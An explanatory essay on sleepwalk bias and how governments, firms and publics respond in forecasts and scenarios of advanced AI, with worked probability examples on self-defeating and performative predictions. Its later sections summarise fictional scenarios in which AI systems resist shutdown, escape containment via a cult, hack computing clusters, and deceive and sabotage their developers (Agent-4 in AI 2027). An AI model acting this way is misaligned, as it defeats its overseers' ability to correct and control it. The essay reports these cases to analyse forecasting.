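# Sleepwalk bias and unresponsive actors in scenarios of the AI future

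## What is sleepwalk bias, and what makes an actor unresponsive?

Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster. The researcher Stefan Schubert coined the term in 2016. People have since used it in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), because many writers who describe how advanced AI could go wrong trace its development year by year but leave governments, companies and the public much as they are today.

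A 2022 story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn is a good example. In it, someone uses an AI model to make a virus, which kills about a thousand people before it dies out. Another model tries to found a cult whose members will free it from its data centre. A medical model hacks a large cluster of computer chips and tries to recruit strangers for an unspecified experiment. People are concerned, but the news is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill in the 2010s".

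Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, quotes the story as an example of what Barnett calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", along with Schubert's objection to it. Schubert pointed out that people understand oil spills, and that one spill does not normally make them fear more. The harm in the story comes from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year, so Schubert expected a much stronger reaction. A reader could share this objection while accepting every technical event in the story.

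The doubt is about the story's actors, meaning the governments, firms, publics, rival developers and other parties whose choices could change its course. An actor is unresponsive if it doesn't change its behaviour when events give it both a reason and the means to do so. The virus is a warning shot, a limited, visible harm that shows a larger danger is real. Schubert expected it to be followed by an adaptive response, which is a change in behaviour, policy or technology that people make because they have noticed a danger or an opportunity.

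### Schubert's claim and Adams's law

Schubert set out the idea in a short forum post, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Its examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the Y2K computer bug. Schubert argues that in most or all of these cases, catastrophe was possible and determined, ingenious effort prevented it. In Schubert's view, the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and because forecasters blur predictions with warnings.

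Schubert accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, and claims only that, on average, others expect this more often than it happens. If a group of forecasters has the bias, that is a *pro tanto* reason to lower its estimate of doom, but stronger reasons could outweigh it, and the group could still be too optimistic overall. Schubert was unsure whether people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential) have the bias. The error seems common, so they may well share it, but they have also thought about these questions for a long time and may have overcome it, or even overcorrected.

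In April 2016, Schubert added a list of five conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely, such as a catastrophe that arrives too fast for anyone to react. He guessed that most people do not distinguish enough between situations that meet these conditions and those that do not. Someone who expects moderate passivity everywhere will overestimate it in most cases and underestimate it in a few. Forecasters therefore have to work out the likely reaction to each danger separately, rather than cut every estimate of disaster by the same fraction.

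A reader of the post connected it with a bolder idea from Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, which he called the Law of Slow-Moving Disasters. In a phone interview for an online *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*, Adams said that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." He applied the law to the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds ours, and concluded that it would probably turn out all right. Elsewhere he supported the law with famines that better farming prevented, oil that did not run out, and a nuclear war and an American debt crisis that never happened.

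Readers disputed the examples on the list. Malthus predicted hunger *if* population grew without limit, which it has not done. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, which is hardly a case of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Others offered tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade as counterexamples. One defender of the law objected that nobody had defined "in time" for these cases. A critic replied that a problem that is still getting worse cannot count as fixed under any definition, and that smoking deaths were still rising worldwide about six decades after people learned that smoking was deadly.

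The critic's objection succeeds against Adams's law, but not against the claim that sleepwalk bias exists. As Schubert replied, Adams makes an all-things-considered claim about how disasters turn out, while sleepwalk bias concerns the gap between what forecasters expect people to do and what people actually do. A single foreseen disaster that nobody stopped refutes Adams's law. But if people sleepwalked into half of all foreseeable disasters, forecasters who expected them to do so in four cases out of five would still have the bias. Schubert's weaker claim is harder to refute or confirm, since a proper test needs a representative sample of predictions and their outcomes.

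### Scenarios, forecasts, warnings and baselines

Whether a gloomy text contains the error depends on what its author means to assert. A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, not necessarily the most likely one. Climate scientists use the word this way. In a workshop report, the IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines scenarios as plausible descriptions that rest on coherent and internally consistent assumptions, and adds that they are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A scenario is internally consistent if all its parts could be true together, given its own assumptions. Such a scenario can still be unlikely, but some AI stories could fail to be even consistent because of how their actors behave. If a government watches AI companies closely in one chapter and ignores a lethal accident at one of them in the next, the author needs to explain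 why.

An unconditional forecast is a probability that already accounts for how people will respond to the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord made such a forecast in the 2020 book *The Precipice* when he estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Ord allowed for the serious efforts he expected people to make, and thought the risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual.

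A warning, by contrast, is a statement of what will happen if nobody acts. A no-policy baseline is a related but more technical scenario that leaves out new policy on purpose, so that analysts can test policies against it. Government budget offices produce such baselines routinely. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), for example, projects that federal debt will rise to 120 percent of GDP in 2036 if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. Congress will surely change some of those laws before then, and the projection is useful because it leaves the changes out. The White House's Office of Management and Budget writes in its *Current Services Estimates* for fiscal 2027 that a baseline is a benchmark for measuring policy changes and can warn of future problems, but is not a prediction. For the same reason, the IPCC (2014) calls its baseline scenarios "counterfactual constructions".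 An older label is "business as usual", which the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022) defines as no additional policies plus a continuation of recent social and economic trends.

A forecaster who leaves out new policy must still decide what counts as no change. Congress votes most of the money for discretionary programs one year at a time, so under a strict reading of current law, those programs would shut down when the money ran out. The budget rules OMB follows instead carry this year's spending forward, adjusted for inflation. The author of an AI baseline must likewise decide whether developers keep testing and patching their models as they do now, or stop doing even that.

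A scenario in which nobody reacts can be a useful warning or baseline, but it is a mistake for its author or a reader to treat it as a forecast. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this confusion explains part of the very wide spread in estimates of AI risk. Some people assume, without saying so, that companies will spend heavily on safety and that governments will regulate strictly. Others assume neither, and both groups give a single number. The post recommends stating these assumptions along with the probability.

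### The error in numbers

Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.6 if there is no response and 0.1 if there is one, and that the probability of a response is 0.7. The unconditional forecast weights the two cases by how likely each is:

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25

It is correct to warn that the chance of disaster is 0.6 if nobody acts. Reporting 0.6 as the overall chance of disaster is the most extreme form of the error, because it sets the probability of a response to zero. A forecaster who makes a milder version of the error might put that probability at 0.3 instead of 0.7 and arrive at 0.45, which is still far too high.

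The omission matters more when the response works well. The gap between warning and forecast is the probability of a response multiplied by the risk it removes, here 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the response lowered the risk only from 0.6 to 0.5, the true forecast would be 0.53, and a forecaster who ignored the response would be off by 0.07. Much of the pessimism about AI comes from expecting responses to reduce the risk only slightly. Barnett describes, but does not share, the view that making AI systems safe may be so difficult that no normal amount of regulation would be enough. People who hold that view can expect plenty of reaction and remain pessimistic, so pointing out sleepwalk bias gives them little reason to change their estimate.

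A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that publishing it causes actions that make it false. Take the same figures, but let the probability of a response equal whatever probability of disaster the forecaster announces. Announcing 0.6 makes a response likely enough to bring the real risk down to 0.30, while announcing 0.1 makes a response so unlikely that the real risk is 0.55. A commenter on the blog post noted that there is normally a number the forecaster can announce that will still be accurate after it is published. At least one such number exists as long as the real risk varies smoothly with the announced one. In this example it is 0.4, because people then respond with probability 0.4 and the risk comes to 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40.

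### Five ways of failing to react

Political scientists call a slow, insufficient or missing response "policy underreaction". The term is too coarse for judging scenarios, and it leaves out some important failures. At least five different things are described as failing to react.

The simplest form of unresponsiveness is no reaction, where everyone carries on despite a visible danger, as in Hobbhahn's story. Only this form is sleepwalking in the strict sense.

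Even a vigorous reaction can come too late. Whether it comes in time depends on the response lag, which is the time from the first visible sign of a danger to an action that takes effect, and on how much time is available. In AI scenarios, the time available depends largely on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An actor with a two-year lag could still respond in time if takeoff lasts a decade, but not if it lasts a month.

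A weak reaction comes in time but is too small for the problem. Tobacco control is an example globally, since public education and regulation reduced tobacco deaths in rich countries while deaths elsewhere kept rising.

In a misdirected reaction, people direct real effort at the wrong target. Barnett's example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law of 1998. Congress meant to stop piracy, but it made bypassing digital locks a crime even when the copying itself was legal. Some critics say this discouraged research on cryptography. Barnett worries more about misdirected AI rules than about having no rules.

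Finally, a reaction can make things worse. The standard example in AI is racing, where developers see how powerful the technology is becoming and cut corners on safety to get there before the others. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* describes how, in 2023, a contest between a few AI labs became one between the largest companies on Earth, all of them well aware of the technology's importance. If the response in the worked example raised the risk from 0.6 to 0.8, the forecast would be 0.74, and a forecaster who left the response out would be too optimistic.

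A bad ending therefore does not prove sleepwalk bias. In a scenario where governments act late or companies race, people are still responding to events, so a critic has to dispute the timing or the incentives. A forecaster can still show some sleepwalk bias by predicting a weak response to a danger that in fact provokes a strong one.

Not every passive actor is unresponsive. In 2011 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a small team working in a basement builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He expected the resulting surge in intelligence to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Governments do nothing in such a scenario because they haven't seen anything that would give them a reason to act. Barnett doubts that AI will arrive that way, but that is a doubt about the technology, not about how governments would react. A government that sees the danger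 but has no power over the developers is not unresponsive either.

### The reverse error

The opposite mistake is to predict a timely and adequate reaction that does not come. An early reader of Schubert's post proposed examples of this "anti-sleepwalk bias": the diplomats who had more than a month to prevent the First World War, the half-empty lifeboats of the *Titanic*, and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert asked whether these were cases of people sleepwalking or of somebody wrongly predicting that they would not. Only wrong predictions count, because anti-sleepwalk bias, like sleepwalk bias, is a forecasting error. The financial crisis fits best, at least in the reader's account, in which traders took risks because they trusted that the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions.

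Ord reports a clearer instance. Many biosecurity specialists expected COVID-19 to cause panic and a burst of spending on defences against future pandemics, and they planned for that spending to fade as memories of the pandemic did. The burst never came, and Ord calls the spending disappointingly weak in Britain and weaker still in the United States.

With the figures used above, a forecaster who assumes the response is certain reports 0.1 instead of the correct 0.25. That is a smaller error than reporting 0.6, but it may do more harm, because people who believe a response is coming have less reason to organise one. Schubert cautioned that the argument about sleepwalk bias carries this danger itself, since optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

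## Why would forecasters leave reactions out?

Forecasters may leave reactions out because reactions are hard to foresee, or because an alarming forecast does more to make people act. A forecaster who overlooks reactions by mistake can correct the forecast, but one who wants to change behaviour may find that the most accurate forecast is not the one most likely to make people act.

### Extending a trend

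Schubert's first explanation was that trends are easier to extend than reactions are to predict. A forecaster can extend a trend in the computing power that AI developers use with little more than past figures. But to predict the reaction, the forecaster has to work out who will notice the trend, what each of them wants and can do, and how they will respond to one another. Past data help less with this because major laws and treaties are rare and seldom resemble earlier ones.

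A past trend already reflects how people reacted while it was forming. If road deaths have fallen for decades, seat belts and speed limits are part of the reason, and anyone who extends the trend assumes that such efforts will continue. Extending the trend leaves out changes in effort, so the forecast is too pessimistic when a danger is growing and people have barely begun to respond, and too optimistic when an old effort is about to lapse.

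*Explaining Social Behavior*, by the social theorist Jon Elster (2007), describes a classic case in which people assume present conditions will continue and ignore how others will react to them. Hog farmers must decide a year ahead how many animals to raise, and they tend to assume this year's price will last. Suppose the price in dollars is 20 minus the number of hogs on the market in thousands, and farmers together raise 1,000 hogs for every dollar of the price they expect. A price of $12 leads them to raise 12,000 hogs, which pushes the price down to $8. They then raise 8,000, and the price returns to $12. The cycle repeats indefinitely. If they had all expected $10, they would have raised 10,000 hogs and received $10.

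With other supply and demand curves, the swings can grow or die out. Elster sees the same pattern in shipbuilding, where high demand leads to overinvestment and then a glut, and among students who choose careers based on current demand for graduates.

### The younger sibling syndrome

Each farmer in this story adjusts his output while assuming that the others will repeat what they did last year. Elster calls this the "younger sibling syndrome", after a remark by the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty that we spontaneously view other people as younger siblings. We know from introspection that we deliberate, doubt and change our plans, but we do not readily assume that others do the same.

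Elster also finds the syndrome in politics. Left-wing members of a Socialist party may vote Communist to pull their own party to the left, without considering how many others have had the same idea, and so give the Communists a victory. In 1997 the French president Jacques Chirac called early elections and lost his majority in parliament. Elster suggests that Chirac may have expected people to vote as they had told pollsters they would, without anticipating that they would draw conclusions about his beliefs from his decision to call the election.

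Forecasters could develop sleepwalk bias if they think other people are less thoughtful than they are. A forecaster who notices a danger but sees ministers and executives this way will expect them to fail to avoid it. Schubert makes this connection himself, citing Elster for the claim that we generally underestimate how much people adjust their actions when circumstances change.

The syndrome can also make people too optimistic. Many countries have made it illegal to lay off workers who have been in a job for, say, two years. Employers responded by outsourcing work or offering temporary contracts, which made jobs less secure. In 1996 Chicago's public school system began to punish badly performing schools, and some teachers inflated their pupils' grades. In both cases, the policy's designers overlooked a reaction.

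A forecast that leaves out people's reactions will be too pessimistic if nearly everyone wants to avoid the outcome, and too optimistic if some people gain by getting around a safeguard. Scenarios about AI usually have room for both kinds of reaction. A forecaster who treated every actor as intelligent might have regulators step in sooner, but would also have some developers search the new rules for loopholes.

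Forecasters can counter the syndrome by having a real person play each actor. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, lists wargames among its sources, alongside trend extrapolation and expert feedback. Someone who plays the US government will at least consider what it could do. But the player may also make the government more attentive than it would really be, because the player knows the game is about AI, while a real president has many other worries.

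### Reactions in equilibrium

Economists have terms for leaving reactions out and for including them. *General equilibrium thinking* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2022), a post for people trying to do as much good as they can, contrasts two ways of choosing an action. In partial equilibrium thinking, you pick the best action while assuming that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. In general equilibrium thinking, you assume that others will adjust to what you do.

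If the career advisers at 80,000 Hours tell thousands of readers that too few people work in some small field, the field may soon have too many. If a charity pays for a health programme, the government may cut its own spending on it. Reactions can also amplify an effort. Tadepalli gives the example of Paul Farmer, a doctor who treated tuberculosis when treatment was very expensive. His work drove the cost down until treatment could compete with the best health programmes.

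Tadepalli thinks people far more often consider only an action's direct effect than include the reactions to it, and admits that including them is hard to do rigorously. The first reactions are hard to weigh, and the reactions to those are even harder. He proposes that analysts first estimate the direct effect, then separately state what the reaction might be and how large they expect it to be. A forecaster could do the same for a disaster.

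In a comment on the post, Schubert separated reactions to one's own actions from reactions to outside events. A donor who funds AI safety research, for example, needs to ask whether other donors will now give less. Sleepwalk bias is mainly a failure by forecasters to consider the second kind of reaction, such as what donors, governments and companies will all do after the first serious accident.

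Another commenter, David Reinstein, objected that "general equilibrium" has a precise meaning in mathematical economics, and suggested "indirect strategic responses" instead. Tadepalli replied that many economists use the term loosely to mean the effects of people adjusting. Reinstein's phrase is safer for forecasting, because "equilibrium" suggests that everyone has finished adjusting. A forecaster who assumes that about a fast-moving danger can easily count on reactions that haven't happened yet, which is the reverse of leaving reactions out.

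Economic models often contain that error, because the people in them foresee too much. In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed the rational expectations hypothesis, which says that people's expectations match, on average, the predictions of the economist's own model. Muth's hog farmers would see the glut coming and expect $10 from the start. A government modelled on them would act on AI before the first accident. Elster agrees that the hog cycle can end once farmers see one another as rational, but he doubts that real people perform the calculations found in the mathematical appendices of economics journals.

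Forecasters who extrapolate trends are therefore likely to leave reactions out, while those who solve for an equilibrium are likely to assume that actors react promptly and with good information.

### Foreseeing problems but not solutions

The physicist David Deutsch gives an explanation that could apply even to forecasters who take their time and think well of other people. His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* builds on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that what people do in the future will depend on what they know by then. Nobody can work out today what someone will discover in ten years, because that would amount to making the discovery now. But many dangers follow from things we already know. A person who tries to look far ahead will therefore see the dangers without the remedies, and the forecast will be too pessimistic.

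Deutsch recalls a prediction from the 1970s that colour television would die out because its screens needed europium, a rare element, to produce red. The reasoning about europium supply was simple, but the prediction failed because engineers later built colour screens that worked differently. Nobody could have deduced that from the size of the reserves.

A forecaster can take future solutions into account without knowing what they will be. Someone in the 1970s could have observed that engineers had often found substitutes for scarce materials, and judged that they would probably do so again. Deutsch's argument therefore explains why forecasters tend to neglect solutions, but it doesn't show that they have to.

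New knowledge creates problems that nobody foresaw, so a forecaster who allows for undiscovered remedies should also allow for undiscovered hazards. The argument also doesn't imply that a solution will come by any particular date. People who are pessimistic about AI often grant that researchers could eventually learn to make very capable systems safe, but doubt that they will do so before companies build them.

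Elster and Deutsch explain different parts of the error. The younger sibling syndrome makes a forecaster underestimate how likely people are to respond. Deutsch's argument suggests that the forecaster will also underestimate how well the response will work. In the earlier worked example, the risk was 0.6 without a response and the correct forecast was 0.25. A forecaster who halves both the probability of a response, from 0.7 to 0.35, and the risk it removes, from 0.5 to 0.25, gets:

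0.6 − 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.51

This is twice the correct figure, and most of the way back to assuming that nobody reacts at all.

### Warnings in the form of predictions

Schubert's other explanation was that forecasters confuse predictions with warnings, perhaps partly on purpose. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert writes that a warning about what would happen if nobody acted is "not necessarily very effective", since everyone knows that somebody will act. Listeners can then dismiss the warning. A prediction that disaster is likely despite everyone's efforts is much more alarming. People who want action therefore have a reason to predict disaster rather than warn of it, and they may do so in the hope that the prediction will lead people to prevent it.

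Climate scientists may leave reactions out on purpose. According to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, they tend to sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers because they fear that mentioning the expected response to their warnings would weaken the worry that motivates it. This is plausible, but the post does not count or compare any statements. Journalists picking out the most striking lines could also explain the difference.

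If this explanation is right, a gloomy public forecast may be weak evidence of what its author privately believes. The author may have thought carefully about how people will react but left those reactions out of the published figure. Asking the author to bet at the published odds would help show whether they believe them.

### When a forecast changes its own target

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea that a published forecast can make itself wrong to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, and concluded that such forecasts could not be valid. The paper's modern example is a traffic service that tells drivers a road is quiet, so they switch to it and the road fills up.

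The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous, mostly in its opposite form, the self-fulfilling prophecy. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition of this as a false description of a situation that leads to new behaviour, which makes the description come true. Merton had already discussed predictions that defeat themselves in a 1936 essay, using Marx as an example. Marx expected the working masses to grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread this prediction, which encouraged workers to organise and bargain together, and this slowed their impoverishment.

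In 1954 three economists challenged Morgenstern's conclusion. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani noted that a public prediction, unlike a private one, can change events, and asked when it will still come true.

Their answer uses a response function, which gives the resulting probability of an event for each probability a forecaster might publish. It can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve is continuous, meaning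 that it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecaster who publishes the probability at that point will be right.

Suppose the danger responds to publicity like this:

real risk = 0.8 − 0.6 × published risk

If the forecast stays private, the risk is 0.8. If the forecaster publishes 0.8, people react and the real risk falls to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32. A published forecast comes true only if it equals the real risk that results, so it must satisfy risk = 0.8 − 0.6 × risk, which gives 0.5.

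A forecaster who did not know the formula could find this number by trial and error. The forecaster publishes 0.8, sees the risk fall to 0.32, and publishes that instead, which raises the risk to 0.61. Publishing 0.61 lowers it to 0.44, and publishing 0.44 raises it to 0.54. Each error is 0.6 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 0.5. If people reacted more strongly, so that each point of published risk changed the real risk by more than one point, the errors would grow, as they do in the unstable version of the hog market.

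Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar theorem for machine learning. When a company repeatedly retrains a model on data that the model's predictions have altered, the model stabilizes if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. The company gets many attempts, but someone forecasting a global catastrophe may get only one. That person has to know the response function in advance, which means predicting how people will react. The mathematics proves that a correct forecast exists, but finding it still requires predicting those reactions, which forecasters tend not to do.

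Forecasters can also make people safer by publishing a higher risk than the self-consistent forecast. In this example, the accurate forecast of 0.5 leaves a risk of 0.5, while publishing 0.8 cuts it to 0.32 and predicting certain disaster cuts it to 0.2. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about being right therefore has an incentive to exaggerate, but only as long as people believe the forecasts. Once people have seen several confident predictions of disaster fail, they may start to discount the next one and react less to the same published number.

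### When no published number comes true

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's result assumes that the response to a forecast has no jumps. Suppose a government acts only if the published risk is at least 0.4, and that its action cuts the real risk from 0.6 to 0.1. If the forecaster publishes any number below 0.4, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 0.6. If the forecaster publishes 0.4 or more, the government acts and the risk falls to 0.1. No published number can therefore match the real risk.

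*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the sociologist Richard Henshel thought real social reactions are seldom continuous, so the 1954 result rarely applies. Some reactions do depend on thresholds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success falls below a fixed cutoff. Governments face a similar either-or choice when they decide whether to pass a law.

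The problem is milder if the forecaster does not know where the threshold lies. Say the government will act at some published risk between 0.2 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. A published risk of 0.3 then triggers action with probability 0.25, and one of 0.5 with probability 0.75. The government still either acts or does nothing, but the probability that it acts now rises smoothly with the published risk. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the real risk is 0.85 minus 1.25 times the published risk, and a forecast of about 0.38 is self-consistent. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the real risk it produces would not find this value, because each step makes the error 1.25 times larger. Starting from 0.40, the next forecasts would be 0.35, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.43.

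If the threshold is known, a forecaster could still be right on average by choosing at random which number to publish. Perdomo proves that such randomised forecasts always exist, however abruptly people react, and that a learning algorithm can find them efficiently from data. In the government example, the forecaster could publish 0.40 about 41 percent of the time and 0.39 the rest of the time. The published numbers and the real risk would then both average 0.394. Each forecast would still be badly wrong, because the risk is 0.1 when the forecaster publishes 0.40 and 0.6 when the forecaster publishes 0.39.

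Perdomo gives another example to show that this sort of accuracy can be worth little. Suppose an event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 below it when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a slightly larger number will match outcomes on average, but will tell people nothing about whether the event will happen. The average squared error will be about 0.25. Publishing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would become almost certain not to happen or almost certain to happen. Perdomo concludes that matching outcomes is not enough for a good social forecast, because the forecaster also influences which outcomes occur.

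These results are useful for schools or websites, where the same kind of prediction recurs thousands of times, but less useful for a unique catastrophe, which has no long run of cases to average over.

A simpler solution is to publish two conditional forecasts, a risk of 0.6 if the government does nothing and 0.1 if it acts. Both remain true whatever the government decides. The government in the example was using the wrong number, because whether to act depends on how much difference the action makes, while a single overall probability already includes the forecaster's guess about the decision. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* makes a comparison with football. Forecasters usually expect Liverpool to win, but its forward Mohamed Salah does not conclude that he can stop scoring goals. Similarly, a government could read that the overall risk was only 0.1, understand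 that this figure depended on its own efforts, and continue them.

### Forecasts that help to cause a race

Some forecasts make the predicted event more likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this with a simple formula in which the real probability moves part of the way towards the published one. Suppose the chance of an AI arms race between two countries would be 0.2 without a published forecast, and that publishing one moves the chance halfway to the forecast. Announcing 0.6 then raises the real chance to 0.4, so the forecast does harm and is still wrong. Only a forecast of 0.2 would match the real chance after publication.

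Countries that watch each other closely could react more sharply to a forecast. Suppose each holds back as long as a race looks unlikely, so that the real chance of a race is 0.1 if the published chance is below 0.5, and 0.9 if it is 0.5 or higher. A forecaster who publishes 0.1 will be right, and so will one who publishes 0.9. Forecasters are ordinarily judged on accuracy, which gives them no reason to prefer the first forecast, although the second leads to a far more dangerous world.

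Critics of *AI 2027* worry about this kind of effect because the story depicts a race between an American and a Chinese developer. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one ending in which the race continues and another in which the leading developer slows down. They state that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy, but their intention does not determine how powerful readers will respond.

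At least one powerful person, US vice president JD Vance, seems to have read *AI 2027*. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance did not name the paper or its author, but six days before the interview came out, the newspaper had published Douthat's conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), so he very probably meant *AI 2027*.

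Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He added that if the United States paused, China might carry on, and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Some readers took this as proof that the scenario had backfired, since Vance had come away thinking about the race. Others were encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. The interview is weak evidence for either view. Officials in Washington had treated new technology as a contest with China for years, and Vance might have given the same answer without reading *AI 2027*. Showing that the scenario encouraged racing would require evidence that it changed his mind or other people's.

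Several of the same authors have since written a scenario with the opposite purpose. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) imagine that humanity makes all AI research public and delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. They describe the work as both a forecast and a recommendation, and hope readers will help make it come true. The governments in the scenario cooperate because the authors think governments should, so their cooperation is not evidence that real governments will.

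## Which actors stand still in AI scenarios?

Everyone outside the team building the AI stands still in the scenario Eliezer Yudkowsky presented in a live debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quotes the phrase he borrowed for it, "a brain in a box in a basement". Because nobody outside the team can see the AI coming, Yudkowsky did not need a theory of how governments, rival firms or the public behave.

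Their passivity depends on assumptions about the technology. The AI has to be cheap enough for a small team to build, it can't earn much money or do visible damage before the end, and its final improvements have to come quickly. Barnett's doubts about such a scenario seem justified, since the leading company in *AI 2027* needs 6 gigawatts of electricity in 2026, and nobody can draw that much power in secret. A company can still hide what its AI can do even when everyone knows where the datacentre is, and some later scenarios rely on this.

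### Accidents that people forget

The accidents in Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 story make the news, so its plot can't depend on secrecy. Hobbhahn wrote it to imagine what the world would look like if AI began to transform society in the mid-2030s. A virus, a cult and a rogue medical model all appear in the story during that decade.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, people forget the headlines, but voters still demand regulation of AI companies, much as they did for banks after the 2008 crisis. Governments respond with laws that achieve almost nothing. Hobbhahn says the laws fail because AI is hard to define in law, regulators have close ties to the companies, and governments fear losing tax revenue if the companies move abroad. Officials also react to individual accidents. Investigators spend a year working out what happened with the cult, and people have to destroy the medical model's whole facility to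 turn it off because it resists so strongly.

These details make the forgetting harder to believe. If voters wanted AI companies regulated like banks, opposition politicians, journalists and competitors would all have good reason to keep talking about a model that recruited a cult. People can dislike an industry for years without remembering any single scandal, so the story is not contradictory, but Hobbhahn would need to explain why nobody keeps bringing this one up.

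Schubert's comparison with oil spills addressed this part of the story. In a longer reply, he said he expected the public to worry more about harm from AI than Hobbhahn did, thought governments were stronger relative to economic incentives, and doubted that their response would be so badly misdirected. He also noted that public worry and government competence are fairly independent, and that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both. Sleepwalk bias would produce that pattern, although Hobbhahn could be right on both counts.

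The threat to relocate is probably Hobbhahn's best argument, because it explains how a government could want strict rules and still not pass them. But a company that moves its headquarters to a lenient country still needs permission to sell in strict ones. Hobbhahn later said that most of the events would probably take half as long as in the story, or less, but that the underlying trends still seemed plausible. If he is right about the speed, people would have less time to forget one accident before the next.

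### Who reacts in *AI 2027*

Almost everyone reacts in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, to speed up research on the next. By March 2027 it has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and by December it has superintelligence. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend, and it deceives them to pursue those goals.

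The US government learns about the danger early. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to defence and security officials, partly because the executive branch is almost the only actor that could stop the company. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. The president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his advisers from the technology industry oppose it. He defers to them and only adds security requirements to a defence contract. Chinese spies then steal Agent-2. In response, the government sends military and intelligence staff to help protect OpenBrain, and later wiretaps its employees and tightens controls on chip exports. By August it also has contingency plans to take computing power from OpenBrain's American rivals and to attack Chinese datacentres.

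Nearly all of this effort is aimed at China. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that escapes human control, which most of the government considers unlikely. The security drive even makes that danger harder to notice, because OpenBrain, fearing leaks, sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety.

In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that could expose it. Company leaders hesitate to pause because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers. The committee hears the case for shutting Agent-4 down and votes 6–4 to keep using it.

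China reacts even earlier. In mid-2026 its leader, who had distrusted software companies, begins to merge the country's AI research into a single national project. The merger and the theft of Agent-2 keep China close enough to frighten Washington, so both governments speed up. China later changes course and seeks an arms control treaty in August 2027. In November its leader, now afraid of misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because he thinks the United States is winning.

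The American public is hostile to AI from the start. About 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026, and by July 2027, 25 percent approve of OpenBrain and 60 percent disapprove. After the leak, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. But the public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when OpenBrain already depends on it, and a committee of ten decides what to do about it.

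Foreign governments know even less. OpenBrain has promised to let Britain's AI Security Institute examine its models before deployment, but defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute never sees the models that OpenBrain keeps for itself. After the leak, European leaders organise summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join the demand. OpenBrain's American competitors also try to stop it and call for regulation in July, but by then the company has the president's support.

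### Where the story does become passive

Until the committee votes, the actors in the scenario react, but late or in the wrong way. The US government defends itself against the wrong danger, China's first response makes the race worse, and the others lack either information or power until it is too late. The vote is close, and if two members had changed sides, OpenBrain would have slowed down, as it does in the scenario's other ending.

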